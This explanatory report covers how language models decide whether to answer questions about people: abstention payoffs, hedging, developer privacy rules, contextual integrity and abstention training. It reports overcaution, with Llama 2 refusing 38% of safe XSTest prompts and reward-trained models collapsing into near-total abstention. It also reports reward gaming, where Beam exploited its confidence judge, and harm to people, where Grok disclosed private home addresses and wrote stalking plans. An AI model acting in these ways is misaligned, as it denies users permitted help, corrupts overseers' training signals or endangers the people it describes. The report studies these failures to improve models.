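*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave the model reasons to abstain in a longer prompt, which asked for its confidence, stated the payoffs, and listed principles such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence." A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1, and abstaining earned 0.4. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns 2p − 1 points on average, so it should answer only when it is more than 70% sure.

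To see whether the model abstained on the right questions, the researchers made it guess the answers to the ones it had declined to answer. These are the results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA.

| Prompt | Questions answered | Wrong among those answered | Errors avoided by abstaining | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 97% | 53% | 5% | 99% |
| Told to reply "I don't know" if uncertain | 29% | 22% | 88% | 47% |
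| I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 64% | 81% |

I-CALM kept far more right answers than the simple instruction did. Zong and colleagues think the simple instruction makes models abstain too often, most severely Llama 3 8B, which answered only 0.2% of the questions. But for GPT-5 mini, the simple instruction did better under the announced payoffs, earning about 0.45 points per question compared with about 0.34 for I-CALM and 0.40 for abstaining every time. Only 64% of the answers GPT-5 mini gave under I-CALM were right, below the 70% threshold. The longer I-CALM prompt struck a better balance between errors and right answers, but it didn't make the model follow the payoffs.

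On GPT-5 mini, a simpler method had a slightly lower error rate than I-CALM, 32% instead of 36%. It ranked the answers by stated confidence and kept the top ones, as many as I-CALM kept. Averaged over three models, though, I-CALM was 28.7% better than the best comparable method on a measure that combines errors avoided with right answers kept.

The reward for abstaining influenced the models more than any other part of the prompt. This seems to conflict with Moon's results, since raising the threshold in that study also raised the reward. Moon suggests that models may respond much more to whether abstaining is rewarded than to the size of the reward. If so, a developer can use a stated reward to make a model more cautious, but still needs to check how often its answers are right.

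### Informative and empty hedges

A hedge is informative if it helps the reader tell which answers are reliable. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about people, gets 60 right and adds "I may be mistaken" to 50 of its answers. If 30 of the hedged answers are right, so are 30 of the other 50, and the warning doesn't help the reader. If only 10 of the hedged answers are right, all 50 of the others are, and the warning is very useful. A disclaimer on every answer doesn't help the reader tell right answers from wrong ones.

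A model could hedge usefully about Tessaly's birthday by being less precise ("in the autumn"), giving a probability ("about 30% likely to be 12 October") or explaining its doubt ("A newspaper reported a birthday concert on 12 October, but I don't have his date of birth"). The explanation is the most helpful because the user can check it and see what is missing. But it is safest when the model has the newspaper report in its context, since a model working from memory could invent the concert as well as the date.

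Readers often disagree about what words for uncertainty mean. In 1951 the CIA analyst Sherman Kent asked colleagues what odds they had in mind when they agreed to call an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Similarly, if a model is 30% sure of a date and writes "possibly 12 October", the user may assume a much higher or lower probability. Giving a number avoids this ambiguity, though it can make a rough estimate look exact.

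The wording of a hedge also affects whether people act on it. Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested this in 2024 with 404 people who answered medical questions, some of them with the help of an AI search engine. When the engine's answers included a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and gave more accurate answers themselves. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect. The experiment didn't cover claims about individuals, where a reader may remember an accusation but forget that it was uncertain.

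A hedge must also apply to the part of the answer that is in doubt. If a user asks, "What year was Orla Venderby convicted of fraud?", the reply "Probably 2015" expresses doubt about the year but confirms the conviction. The model should first address the assumption that she was convicted, for instance by replying, "I have no reliable information that she was ever convicted of fraud."

Since hedging an accusation does little to reduce the harm, the model should abstain if it isn't sure enough to make the claim outright.

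### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI published the latest version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In the accompanying announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it has reorganized the guidance around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model knows and what it is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

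OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report that an earlier update, on 18 August, added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. Both changes affect questions about people. For example, the question about the year of Venderby's conviction has a false or unsupported premise.

These principles don't specify how confident a model should be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues call the December 2025 version's ranking of right answers, abstentions and wrong answers vague. The ranking includes no numbers, so it is consistent with a confidence threshold of either 10% or 90%. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the October version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and don't show what the model should do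 in difficult cases.

OpenAI's models may also fall short of the Spec. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Guo and Wolfe's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (March 2026) presents tests of how closely models follow the Spec.

Anthropic's equivalent document is its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's approach as based on principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's as based on character and virtue. In the constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence and to avoid deliberate vagueness, and notes that a model can decline to answer without being vague. By that standard, "I don't know his birthday" is a better reply than a heavily qualified date, unless the model has a real clue such as the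 concert. Even if a calibrated model gives the date a 30% chance of being right, whether that is enough to answer depends on what the user will do with the date and who would suffer if it were wrong.

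## Which true facts about a person should a model withhold?

A model that is certain of a stranger's home address should still not give it out. The average value of an answer shows why confidence doesn't help here, once we count the person whom the answer describes. Suppose a right answer is worth v to the user but does harm H to that person, a wrong answer does harm W, and the model is right with probability p. Answering is then worth on average

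p × (v − H) − (1 − p) × W

If H is greater than v, the result is negative however sure the model is, so no correctness threshold is high enough to justify answering. When a true disclosure does more net harm than a false one, the expected net harm grows as p rises. H is close to zero for the year Orla Venderby joined the council, so the ordinary threshold applies. Nobody can measure H for every fact about every person, so developers rely on written rules.

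### OpenAI's rule

OpenAI has published a more specific rule than its main competitors. In its October Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to decline requests for someone's private or sensitive details, even those that anyone could find on the web. For public figures, models should provide information that is generally public and unlikely to do harm. OpenAI adds that context partly determines what is private, and that models should cite a source for personal data when they can.

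In OpenAI's main example, a user in Toronto asks for the mayor's phone number and email address. The model should give the details of the mayor's office, and OpenAI counts a refusal as a violation. When the user then asks for her personal mobile number, the model should decline and offer the office details again or help with official channels. Both numbers reach the same official, but the city publishes the office number for residents to use.

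Three other examples show where OpenAI draws the line:

- **Estate agents.** A user wants a list of agents in a Texas town. The model should give their contact details, because self-employed people advertise them to get work.
- **Employees of a company.** A user who wants a business partnership asks for all the staff's emails, home addresses, phone numbers and credit card details. The model should refuse to share the private details, even leaked ones, but suggest another way to approach the company.
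- **An alumni directory.** A user uploads the directory and asks for a table of names, class years and phone numbers. The model should make it, because the user already has the data and reformatting it adds little risk. It should not fill in numbers that are missing from the file.

The privacy rule is at the Spec's highest level, "root". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes root-level rules as boundaries that neither users nor developers can override, so a company that builds a people-search app on OpenAI's models can't switch the rule off. OpenAI also states in a leaflet about its privacy practices that it trains its models to decline some requests for data about individuals even when the data is public.

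OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since October 2025. It mentioned no change to the privacy rule in its release notes for the December 2025 and August 2026 versions. In the newest version, of 29 October 2026, OpenAI made harm minimization one of the document's five underlying values. Mowshowitz compared that version with the previous one and found that OpenAI now puts more emphasis on "exposing private personal information" and less on physical harm when it explains what root-level rules should prevent. He considers this a change for the worse, though he thinks most of the key elements survive.

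The examples in the privacy section of OpenAI's Model Spec (October 2025 version) all involve contact details or financial data. The section has no example about a birthday or an old conviction, and it doesn't define "public figure". The mayor of Toronto is clearly a public figure, but a model has to use its own judgement about a town councillor or someone who appeared in one viral video six years ago.

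### What other developers publish

Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. Its constitution for Claude lists privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among many values to weigh, without a separate rule for personal facts. It also suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the best policy for all of them. If a thousand people ask for a private person's address, nearly all may want to send a card. But they can ask the person for it, and a single stalker among them could do irreparable harm.

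Google, Meta and xAI have mainly published rules for users. Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, revised in December 2024, forbids tracking or monitoring people without their consent. Meta's policy for Llama 3.2 forbids users to disclose or infer private information about individuals without a legal right to do so. xAI's terms of service prohibit "violating a person's privacy", as Harrison Dupré reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* (2025). xAI's model card for Grok described filters against harmful requests, but did not list requests for personal information among them.

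A ban on misuse by users doesn't determine how the model should respond to a name followed by the word "address", because the model can't tell from that message what the user intends. These three policies also don't distinguish an official's office number from a personal one, or specify how a model should handle birthdays and old convictions.

Some chatbots are more careful than their developers' published rules suggest. In *Dear Chatbots*, Sherman (2026) asked Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI, "can you provide me with someone's home address?" All four declined. But the question named nobody, so they had no address to disclose and might have responded differently to a real name.

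Sherman then asked Gemini and ChatGPT where else to look. Both suggested property records, court files and people-search services, which are run by data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information. Gemini immediately named four people-search services. ChatGPT described them in general terms, then named ten when Sherman asked for a list. Both chatbots warned against stalking and harassment, but a stalker could still have learned where to look from either conversation.

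### Contextual integrity

OpenAI's rule depends on context without specifying which parts of the context matter. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum offers an answer in her theory of contextual integrity, which she set out in a 2004 article and in the book *Privacy in Context* (2010). She argues that people don't expect to keep all information about themselves secret. They expect it to move in ways that fit the setting in which they shared it. To judge whether a disclosure is proper, we need to know:

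- whom the information is about
- who sends it
- who receives it
- what type of information it is
- on what terms it passes, for example in confidence, with consent, or because a law requires it.

A patient who tells a doctor about her depression expects the doctor to tell a specialist in order to treat her. If the doctor tells her employer, the information is just as true, but the recipient and the purpose are wrong. Nissenbaum accepts that a practice that breaks with custom may be justified if it serves the aims of the setting, such as good medical care, better than the old practice did.

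The theory explains why "it's already public" is a weak defence for disclosing a fact. Venderby's neighbours know where she lives, and one of them might properly direct a delivery driver to her door. A chatbot that gives her address to anyone who types her name shares it with a very different set of people, without any conditions.

It is harder to apply to a chatbot than to a doctor, because a model seldom knows who the user is and can't check a stated purpose. A stalker can claim to be a long-lost cousin. OpenAI's example of the mayor suggests a way around this. The model invites the user to explain why he wants to reach her, but it uses his explanation only to decide which official channel to recommend, and withholds her mobile number whatever he says.

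A user's stated purpose is more useful as a reason to withhold a fact than as a reason to share it. People have little reason to invent a bad motive, so if a user writes that he wants to confront his former girlfriend, the model should believe him and withhold even her employer's name.

Models have also struggled to apply these norms when they had information about who should receive what. Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues tested this in 2023 with scenarios based on Nissenbaum's theory. GPT-4 revealed private information in 39% of the cases where people would have withheld it, and ChatGPT did so in 57%. Newer models may do better, but developers can't assume that a model will protect privacy just because it can explain it well.

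### Birthdates, addresses, employers and old convictions

Hesper Quillane, another invented resident of Haskmoor, is a bookkeeper who has never sought public attention. The table shows how contextual integrity applies to her and to Venderby, the councillor, when the user gives no purpose and the model has a reliable source.

| Fact | Venderby (public figure) | Quillane (private person) |
|---|---|---|
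| Birthdate | Give the year, and the full date if she has published it | Withhold |
| Home address | Withhold, and offer the council's address | Withhold, unless she advertises it as her business address |
| Employer | Give | Give if she or her employer publishes it for clients |
| Old conviction | Give if it bears on her office | Withhold |

**Birthdates** help to identify people. Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that a birthdate, sex and five-digit ZIP code were enough to single out 87% of Americans, and Philippe Golle put the figure at 63% in 2006. Banks and clinics also ask for birthdates to check who is calling. Disclosing a film star's birthdate makes almost no difference because encyclopedias already list it, but disclosing Quillane's could give a fraudster the one detail he lacks.

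Fame weakens the claim to privacy for most facts, but not for a home address. More people are angry with Venderby than with Quillane, and residents who want to complain can write to the council. A model that treats "public figure" as general permission to disclose would give out Venderby's address more readily than Quillane's, when it should be less willing to.

A councillor's **employer** matters because residents need to know whether she votes on contracts that benefit the firm. But an employer's name can show where someone will be on a weekday morning. In 1999 a man in New Hampshire bought a woman's work address from an information broker and shot her dead as she left work. If a user seems to be pursuing Quillane, the model should withhold the name of her firm, even though the firm's website includes her photograph.

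Whether a model should withhold an **old conviction** depends on how long ago it was as well as on who is asking. Under Britain's Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974, many convictions become "spent" after a set period, and people don't have to reveal them when they apply for most jobs. Some employers, such as schools, can still learn about many of them through official checks. A fraud conviction is relevant to Venderby's votes on the council's budget, but a shoplifting case from her teens is not.

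The hardest case in the table is Quillane's conviction, if it was for stealing from a client. Someone about to trust her with a company's accounts has a legitimate interest in it. But the model can't tell that person from a spiteful neighbour, and it may confuse Quillane with somebody else of the same name. It could direct the client to a professional body or an official check, which can confirm her identity and apply the time limits. This protects Quillane, but clients who don't check may hire her without knowing about the conviction.

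### How much should public availability count?

A rule that withholds facts already online would harm people who have good reasons to look them up. Governments open land registers so that buyers can find out who owns a house, and court files so that the public can see how judges treat defendants. If chatbots refuse to discuss these records, private investigators will still use them, but people without money or research skills will lose an inexpensive way to do the same. A reporter may need to show that a minister lives in a house owned by a government contractor. An adopted woman may be looking for her brother. A potter who works from home wants customers to find the workshop and loses sales if a model withholds the address.

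Withholding a fact may also protect nobody if the user can find it in seconds with a search engine. OpenAI similarly allows its model to reproduce private phone numbers from the alumni directory because the user already has them.

But a user may still lack a fact that is available online. Sherman writes that someone who wanted a paper record about a person once had to know roughly where that person lived, visit a government building and ask for it. Data brokers have reduced this to typing a name and paying a few dollars. Sherman adds that abusers have used people-search services for decades to find, assault and even murder their victims, most of them women. A chatbot makes the search easier still, because it can sort through conflicting entries and give one answer.

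The US Supreme Court relied on a similar distinction in a 1989 case about criminal records that the FBI had compiled. Much of the information was already public in courthouses and police stations around the country, but the scattered originals were hard to find. The Court called this "practical obscurity" and held that, because of it, people still had a privacy interest in the compiled record.

The same reasoning applies when a model assembles facts that are harmless one at a time. Suppose Quillane's firm publishes her office hours, a running club posts her times from its Tuesday sessions, and a school newsletter thanks her for helping at the gate. A model that checks each fact separately might approve all of them, but together they show a stranger where she will be for much of the week and where to find her child. The model therefore has to judge what someone could do with the whole answer,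 combined with what it has already provided in the conversation.

A model has the most reason to answer when the user starts from a record or an institution, for instance by asking who owns a building or how a court decided a case, and the least when the user starts from a private person's name and wants to know where that person is. For many legitimate searches, a model can help without revealing a location. It can tell the adopted woman about registers that put relatives in touch only if both agree, and it can help the reporter interpret a land record that he has obtained himself. But no rule will perfectly separate legitimate searches from harmful ones, since instructions for using property records, for example, help stalkers as well as reporters.

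Too much caution is a measurable fault. XSTest, a set of prompts that Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, contains 250 safe requests that resemble unsafe ones. Some ask for public information about real people and organizations, and others for the "private" details of fictional characters. Meta's Llama 2, with its original instructions, fully refused 38% of the 250. Because Llama 2 is an old model and the figure includes requests unrelated to personal information, it shows only that over-refusal can be severe. Developers who report how often their models protect private addresses should also report how often those models refuse to give public information, such as a mayor's office number.

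### What changes when the model can search

Without search, a model can disclose only what it has memorized or can guess, which rarely includes a private person's address or birthdate. Search removes this limit. Even if Quillane's name never appeared in its training data, a model can find her on a data broker's site, match the entry to her workplace and return her address with a link. Training the model to decline questions about unfamiliar people won't prevent this, because the search supplies the answer.

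Harrison Dupré's test of Grok in December 2025 shows how far this can go. Futurism, an online technology magazine, gave the free web version 33 names of people who weren't public figures, with prompts as short as the name and the word "address". These were the results:

| Grok's response | Names |
|---|---|
| Correct, current home address | 10 |
| Correct but outdated home address | 7 |
| Correct work address | 4 |
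| Addresses or other details of different people | 12 |
| Flat refusal | 1 |

The counts add up to 34, so the categories must overlap slightly. The sample is small, but a success rate of about 30% on current home addresses is alarming for a tool that anyone could use for free. Sherman notes that Futurism's screenshots show a data broker listed as the source of at least some of the addresses, which indicates that Grok found them by searching and had not memorized them.

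Although the prompts asked only for an address, Grok often added phone numbers, email addresses, and the names and addresses of relatives. One reply included several of a person's children. In two cases, Grok asked the tester to choose between two answers, each listing names, contact details, and addresses. If xAI trains its models on such choices, picking the more complete list would train Grok to disclose more.

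The 12 responses about other people were dangerous in a different way, because they could send a violent person to a stranger's home. Better accuracy would protect those strangers, but it would also lead more stalkers to the people they are looking for. A developer can reduce the harm from most questions by making the model more accurate, but only withholding the answer works when the question is about a private address.

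A model that can search the web can still decline to disclose personal information. In Futurism's test, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all declined comparable requests and cited privacy. The test is a year old and covered one version of Grok, so newer versions may behave differently. xAI did not respond to Futurism's request for comment.

Journalists documented other disclosures by Grok at about the same time. Wilkins, in *Grok Appears to Have Doxxed Dave Portnoy’s Home Address*, described how the chatbot seemed to post the exact address of Portnoy, the founder of the media company Barstool Sports, on X. Users had asked for it after Portnoy shared a picture of his front lawn. Grok also disclosed the legal name and birthdate of the adult performer that Ha and colleagues mention. Performers use stage names to keep their work separate from the rest of their lives, so a model can do serious harm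 by linking the two names.

A few days after the address test, Harrison Dupré reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok Is Providing Extremely Detailed and Creepy Instructions for Stalking* that Grok had also written plans for following people. It provided map links to hotels where it claimed a user could "surprise" a celebrity. The purpose of a request for such a plan is explicit, so a model doesn't need to guess the user's intentions.

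The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a public monitor of harm caused by AI. Its entry *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals* (2025) classifies the disclosures as an incident rather than a hazard, on the grounds that Grok had already given out the information in multiple cases. The entry draws on press coverage, so it doesn't add independent evidence that the disclosures happened.

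### What a refusal gives away

If a model answers "I can't share that" only when it has the person's address, a user can tell from the refusal that it has the address, as in the example of Venderby's address. The user can then concentrate on tricking the model into revealing it.

Even an imperfect pattern of refusals helps the user infer which facts the model has. Suppose someone asks for the addresses of 1,000 people, and the model has 200 of them. If it answers "I can't share that" for 180 of those 200 people and for 80 of the other 800, then 180 of the 260 refusals are about addresses it has, so a refusal raises the probability that the model has an address from 20% to 69%. If the model gives the same reply about all 1,000 people, the probability stays at 20%.

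A refusal reveals more when the question is about convictions than when it is about an address. Everyone lives somewhere, so refusing to give an address reveals only that the model has it. But most people have no criminal record, so a refusal can reveal that a person has one, which is the sensitive part. If a landlord asks about ten applicants and the model replies "I found no convictions" for nine of them and "I can't discuss that" for the tenth, the landlord will conclude that the tenth has a conviction, even though the model gave no details.

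To prevent this, the model must decide whether to withhold based on the question, not the answer. It could decline to discuss the criminal records of all private people, whether or not they have one. For Venderby, it could report only convictions relevant to her office, and give the same reply whether it finds nothing or only the shoplifting case. If a user asks what year Quillane was convicted, the model should point out that the user is assuming a conviction, and add that it neither confirms nor denies such claims about private people. A clear denial would be better for Quillane if there were no conviction, but if the model gave denials to innocent people, users would take every refusal as a sign of guilt.

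Governments have used this method for decades. In 1975 the journalist Harriet Phillippi asked the CIA for records about the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the agency had used to recover part of a Soviet submarine. The CIA refused to confirm or deny having any. US agencies now often give the same response when someone requests another person's investigative file. OpenAI's Model Spec likewise tells models to avoid confirming or denying that confidential instructions exist. The October 2025 privacy section has no equivalent for facts about people, although the sample refusal for the mayor's mobile number covers private contact details in general.

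Wording refusals the same way isn't enough if the model's behaviour differs. A chatbot that searches for Quillane's address, displays the pages it opened and then declines to answer has shown the user where to look, so it should refuse before searching. If part of a request is acceptable, such as finding a potter's workshop, it can search only business listings.

A uniform reply can also be dishonest, depending on its wording. "I don't know" is false whenever the model has the address, and "I can't share that" suggests that the model has an address even when it doesn't. "I don't give out private home addresses, whether or not I can find them" is true in both cases. Gemini came close to this wording when it told Sherman that it could not "provide or search for" home addresses.

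Even with the honest version, a user can't tell whether the model lacks the address or is withholding it. Quillane can't tell either if she asks what the model has stored about her, because the model can't verify who she is and has to treat her like a stranger.

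## How are models trained to abstain only when they do not know?

Developers can list the facts a model should withhold, but they can't list the facts it doesn't know. They have to question the model to find those, then train it on the results. The aim is selective abstention, which means the model abstains when it doesn't know the answer but still answers when it does. A model is easily taught to reply "I don't know", but it is much harder to keep it from giving that reply to questions it could have answered.

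### Finding out what a model knows

Most methods use some version of this recipe:

1. Collect thousands of questions whose answers are on record.
2. Ask the model each question several times and count the right answers.
3. Mark the question as known if the share of right answers reaches a chosen level, and as unknown if it doesn't.
4. Fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. The examples give the right answer to known questions and "I don't know" to unknown ones.
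5. Test the model on new questions, counting right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately.

*Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024) sets the level in step 3 at 100%, so a question is counted as unknown if even one sampled answer is wrong. If a model names Orla Venderby's law firm correctly nine times out of ten, this rule trains it to say it doesn't know where she works. A lower level would let the model give that answer, but it would also train the model to answer some questions it often gets wrong.

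Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) described an early version of the recipe in *R-Tuning*. They asked the model each training question once and compared its reply with the recorded answer. They then trained the model to give the recorded answer, followed by "I am sure" if its reply had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. A model trained this way answers first and then rates its answer, so an application can hide answers rated as unsure.

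Zhang and colleagues tested three models with 3 to 13 billion parameters and scored them out of 100, with higher scores for models that were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. On topics outside the training set, the largest model scored 77 after R-Tuning and 64 after ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions. The middle-sized model scored slightly lower with R-Tuning (75 against 78). On questions that have no answer, such as those about made-up concepts, the R-Tuning models refused 87% to 99% of the time, compared with 1% to 35% after ordinary fine-tuning. Those rates are limited evidence that the models abstain only when they should, since a model that refused everything would score 100%.

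Developers have to make new labels for each model. Suppose a large model can recall who employs Venderby and a small one can't. Training the small model with the large model's labels teaches it to name a law firm that it has no record of, while training the large model with the small one's labels teaches it to say it doesn't know something it can recall. A model's labels can also go out of date, because later training changes what it can recall.

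Researchers have since varied both the labels and the training. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) bases its labels on the model's internal state rather than its replies. It also describes methods that train on pairs of better and worse replies, or that add a "rejection" token to the model's vocabulary. According to the paper, abstention training can leave a model either too cautious or too ready to answer.

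### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Fine-tuning a model on true facts it didn't already know can teach it to answer without knowledge instead of abstaining. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured this effect in Google's PaLM 2-S. They took questions about people, places and organisations from Wikidata and collected 170 answers to each from the model, using ten prompts. They labelled 36% of the questions unknown because the model never answered them correctly.

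They then built training sets of equal size, with only correct answers but different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the known facts quickly and the unknown ones slowly. When the researchers stopped training at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model had learned few of the unknown facts and they had done little harm. After 50 passes, it had memorized them all, and its accuracy on new questions had fallen.

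Accuracy fell from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8% after 50 passes when half the facts in the training set were unknown to the model, and from 37.5% to 25.8% when all of them were. The model's accuracy on questions it had reliably answered before fine-tuning also dropped, from 95.6% to 55.8%.

Gekhman and colleagues summarized the relationship with a simple equation:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

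K is the share of the training set that consists of known facts the model has learned, and U is the same share for unknown facts. In the half-and-half mixture, U rises to 0.5 once the model has memorized everything, which lowers accuracy by about 4 percentage points. Accuracy also fell on types of question that were not in the training set, though by less (3.0 × U). This suggests that the model had learned a general tendency to answer without knowledge, although the experiment covered only one model.

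Replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" largely prevented the damage. These are the results per 100 test questions for the half-and-half mixture, calculated from the published percentages.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers, stopped at the best moment | 43 | 57 | 0 |
| True answers, 50 passes | 39 | 61 | 0 |
| "I don't know" for unknown facts, stopped at the best moment | 36 | 22 | 41 |
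| "I don't know" for unknown facts, 50 passes | 34 | 21 | 44 |

At the best point, the new labels removed 35 wrong answers and 7 right ones. An ordinary accuracy score would make the change look like a failure because it counts only right answers.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarizes later work by Kang and colleagues that helps explain why the labels have so much influence. They found that when a fine-tuned model is asked a question it can't answer, it imitates the replies that were paired with unknown facts in its training. It gives a confident date if those replies were confident dates, and abstains if they were "I don't know". R-Tuning falls in between, because it trains the model to give the unfamiliar answer and then express doubt about it.

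*Stick to What You Know* (2026) reviews other studies that found the same harm in longer texts and in general instruction data. In the experiments on invented biographies, Zucchet and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on new people quickly damaged its recall of the people it had already learned, well before it had learned the new ones. Mixing old biographies into the new data only partly helped. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) proposes self-distillation, in which an earlier copy of the model acts as a teacher during further training.

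Leaving out every fact that the model sometimes gets wrong can lower accuracy. Gekhman and colleagues got 40.5% accuracy by training only on facts the model always got right, and 43.6% by training on facts it got right some of the time. A developer who counts a fact as "known" only if the model always gets it right may therefore lose some of the most useful training examples.

These results matter to any organization that wants a chatbot to answer questions about its own people. Suppose Haskmoor council fine-tunes a model on its staff directory, which contains hundreds of facts that appear nowhere else. The model may take many passes to learn them, and by then it may be more likely to invent employers and job titles for people who aren't in the directory. Letting the model look people up in the directory instead would avoid this problem.

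### Rewarding abstention

Fine-tuning shows a model which reply to give, while reinforcement learning lets it try replies and makes the ones that earn more reward more likely. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used version, the model answers the same question several times, and training compares each reply's reward with the group's average.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0.5, and a wrong answer earns 0. A model asked for Venderby's employer answers eight times.

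| Reply | Number | Reward | Difference from the average (0.375) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right firm | 2 | 1 | +0.625 |
| "I don't know" | 2 | 0.5 | +0.125 |
| Wrong firm | 4 | 0 | −0.375 |

The two right answers contribute +1.25 in total and the four wrong ones −1.5, so the net effect is to make the model more likely to abstain. This is the right outcome, because the model was right in only a third of its attempts, and answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model is right more than half the time.

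If the model gives eight wrong dates when asked for Venderby's birthday, each reply gets a reward of 0. No reply scores above the average, so the model learns nothing from them. It can learn to abstain on this question only if at least one of the eight replies is an abstention. Developers therefore usually fine-tune the model to abstain sometimes before they start rewarding abstention.

A popular training scheme called TruthRL gives a model +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. *TIAR* (2026) points out that this fixes the threshold for answering at a 50% chance of being correct. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that a developer who wants a different threshold generally has to retrain the model.

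Retraining with a different reward doesn't reliably move the threshold either. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) reports an experiment that kept the reward at +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones and varied the reward for abstaining. At −1, the same as for a wrong answer, the models answered almost everything. At −0.9 they abstained much more. Raising the reward further, to 0, changed little, although in theory it should raise the confidence a model needs before answering from 5% to 50%.

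If the reward for abstaining is too high, a model can stop answering altogether. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a small model on school maths problems with a reward for "I don't know". Before this training, it got 70% of its attempts right. When the reward for abstaining was high enough relative to the reward for a right answer, the model ended up answering at most a fifth of the test problems. A selective model would have kept answering the problems it could reliably solve. The collapse never happened when the average reward for an attempt was higher than the reward for abstaining, in this test or in six related ones on logic and computer code.

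A model that abstains every time has trouble recovering, because all the replies in a group then get the same reward and training has nothing to reinforce (*KARL*, 2026). Rewards for good calibration can also lead a model to abstain almost every time. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a model with 4 billion parameters abstained on 3% of maths problems before training and on about 99% after training with either of two standard calibration rewards. This is probably because a model can get a nearly perfect calibration score by giving no answer and reporting zero confidence.

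Training can penalize the model for abstaining on questions that have an answer. In *Abstain-R1* (2026), removing this penalty sharply reduced accuracy on answerable questions, and a penalty of 1 point worked better than one of half a point. *TIAR* instead adjusts the reward for abstaining on each question. The model earns 1 point for abstaining if all its attempts at the question fail, and nothing if half succeed.

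### How the trade-off is plotted

Researchers compare these methods by plotting the share of questions a model answers, called coverage, against the share of those answers that are wrong. A model that abstains more usually gets a smaller share of its answers wrong, but this may only mean that it has become more cautious. Training has improved its judgement only if it has a lower error rate at the same coverage, or answers more questions at the same error rate.

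Some abstention training also makes models decline questions they should answer. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models that answer using retrieved documents. One method raised a small model's rate of correct abstention from 36% to 89%, but the model then attempted only 44% of the questions it should have answered, and its accuracy fell from 49% to 23%. *DeclineCraft* concludes that this kind of fine-tuning shifts the balance between answering and abstaining without improving the trade-off. The comparison is a little unfair because the method trains models to abstain whenever the documents lack the answer, while the test also accepts answers from memory.

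### Knowledge calibration in Beam

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes in unusual detail how a large model was trained to abstain. Reflection is an American AI company, and Beam, its first model with downloadable weights, has 501 billion parameters.

Reflection generated short questions from documents in Beam's training text, so a right answer depended on what the model had retained. Some of the published examples are about personal facts, such as the year a photographer opened a studio. Reflection then trained Beam in three stages.

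Beam rarely abstained at first, so Reflection seeded the behavior by fine-tuning the model on examples, about two-thirds of them abstentions and one-third right answers. An earlier version of Beam generated these examples by answering each question 16 times at each of six levels of reasoning effort. Reflection took abstentions from questions on which that version mostly abstained and was never right, and right answers from questions on which it was mostly right and never wrong.

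**Choosing questions.** Reflection dropped any question on which 16 new replies all earned the same reward, because the model learns nothing from such questions. It sorted the rest into five bands by average reward and took equal numbers from each, so that neither easy nor very hard questions dominated.

The reward was 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. These questions made up about 3% of Beam's reinforcement learning. Reflection had first tried five levels of reward, with separate scores for confident and hedged answers, but the model learned to exploit the program that judged confidence from an answer's wording. The final version treated a hedged answer as an abstention.

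As training went on, Beam made confident errors less often, while its accuracy on questions whose answers it had known at the start stayed roughly the same. Before the reinforcement learning, Beam gave wrong answers at high reasoning effort to 41% of the test questions on which it abstained at low effort. Afterwards, the figure was 12%. Reflection notes that the training taught Beam no new facts, so it reduced the number of wrong answers without increasing the number of right ones.

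Beam still isn't the best model of its kind at abstaining only when it does not know. It scored 10.8 on AA-Omniscience, a test that combines right answers, wrong answers and abstentions into one score, compared with 22.6 for GLM 5.3 and 6.6 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Reflection does not report separate results for questions about people.

The reward also has two drawbacks for personal facts. It sets a single threshold of 50%, so a model that is 60% confident that someone has a criminal conviction earns more on average by saying so than by abstaining. And a correct hedge earns no more than "I don't know", so the reward did not encourage Beam to answer "in the autumn" when it was unsure of the exact date.

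### Training the model or training a checker

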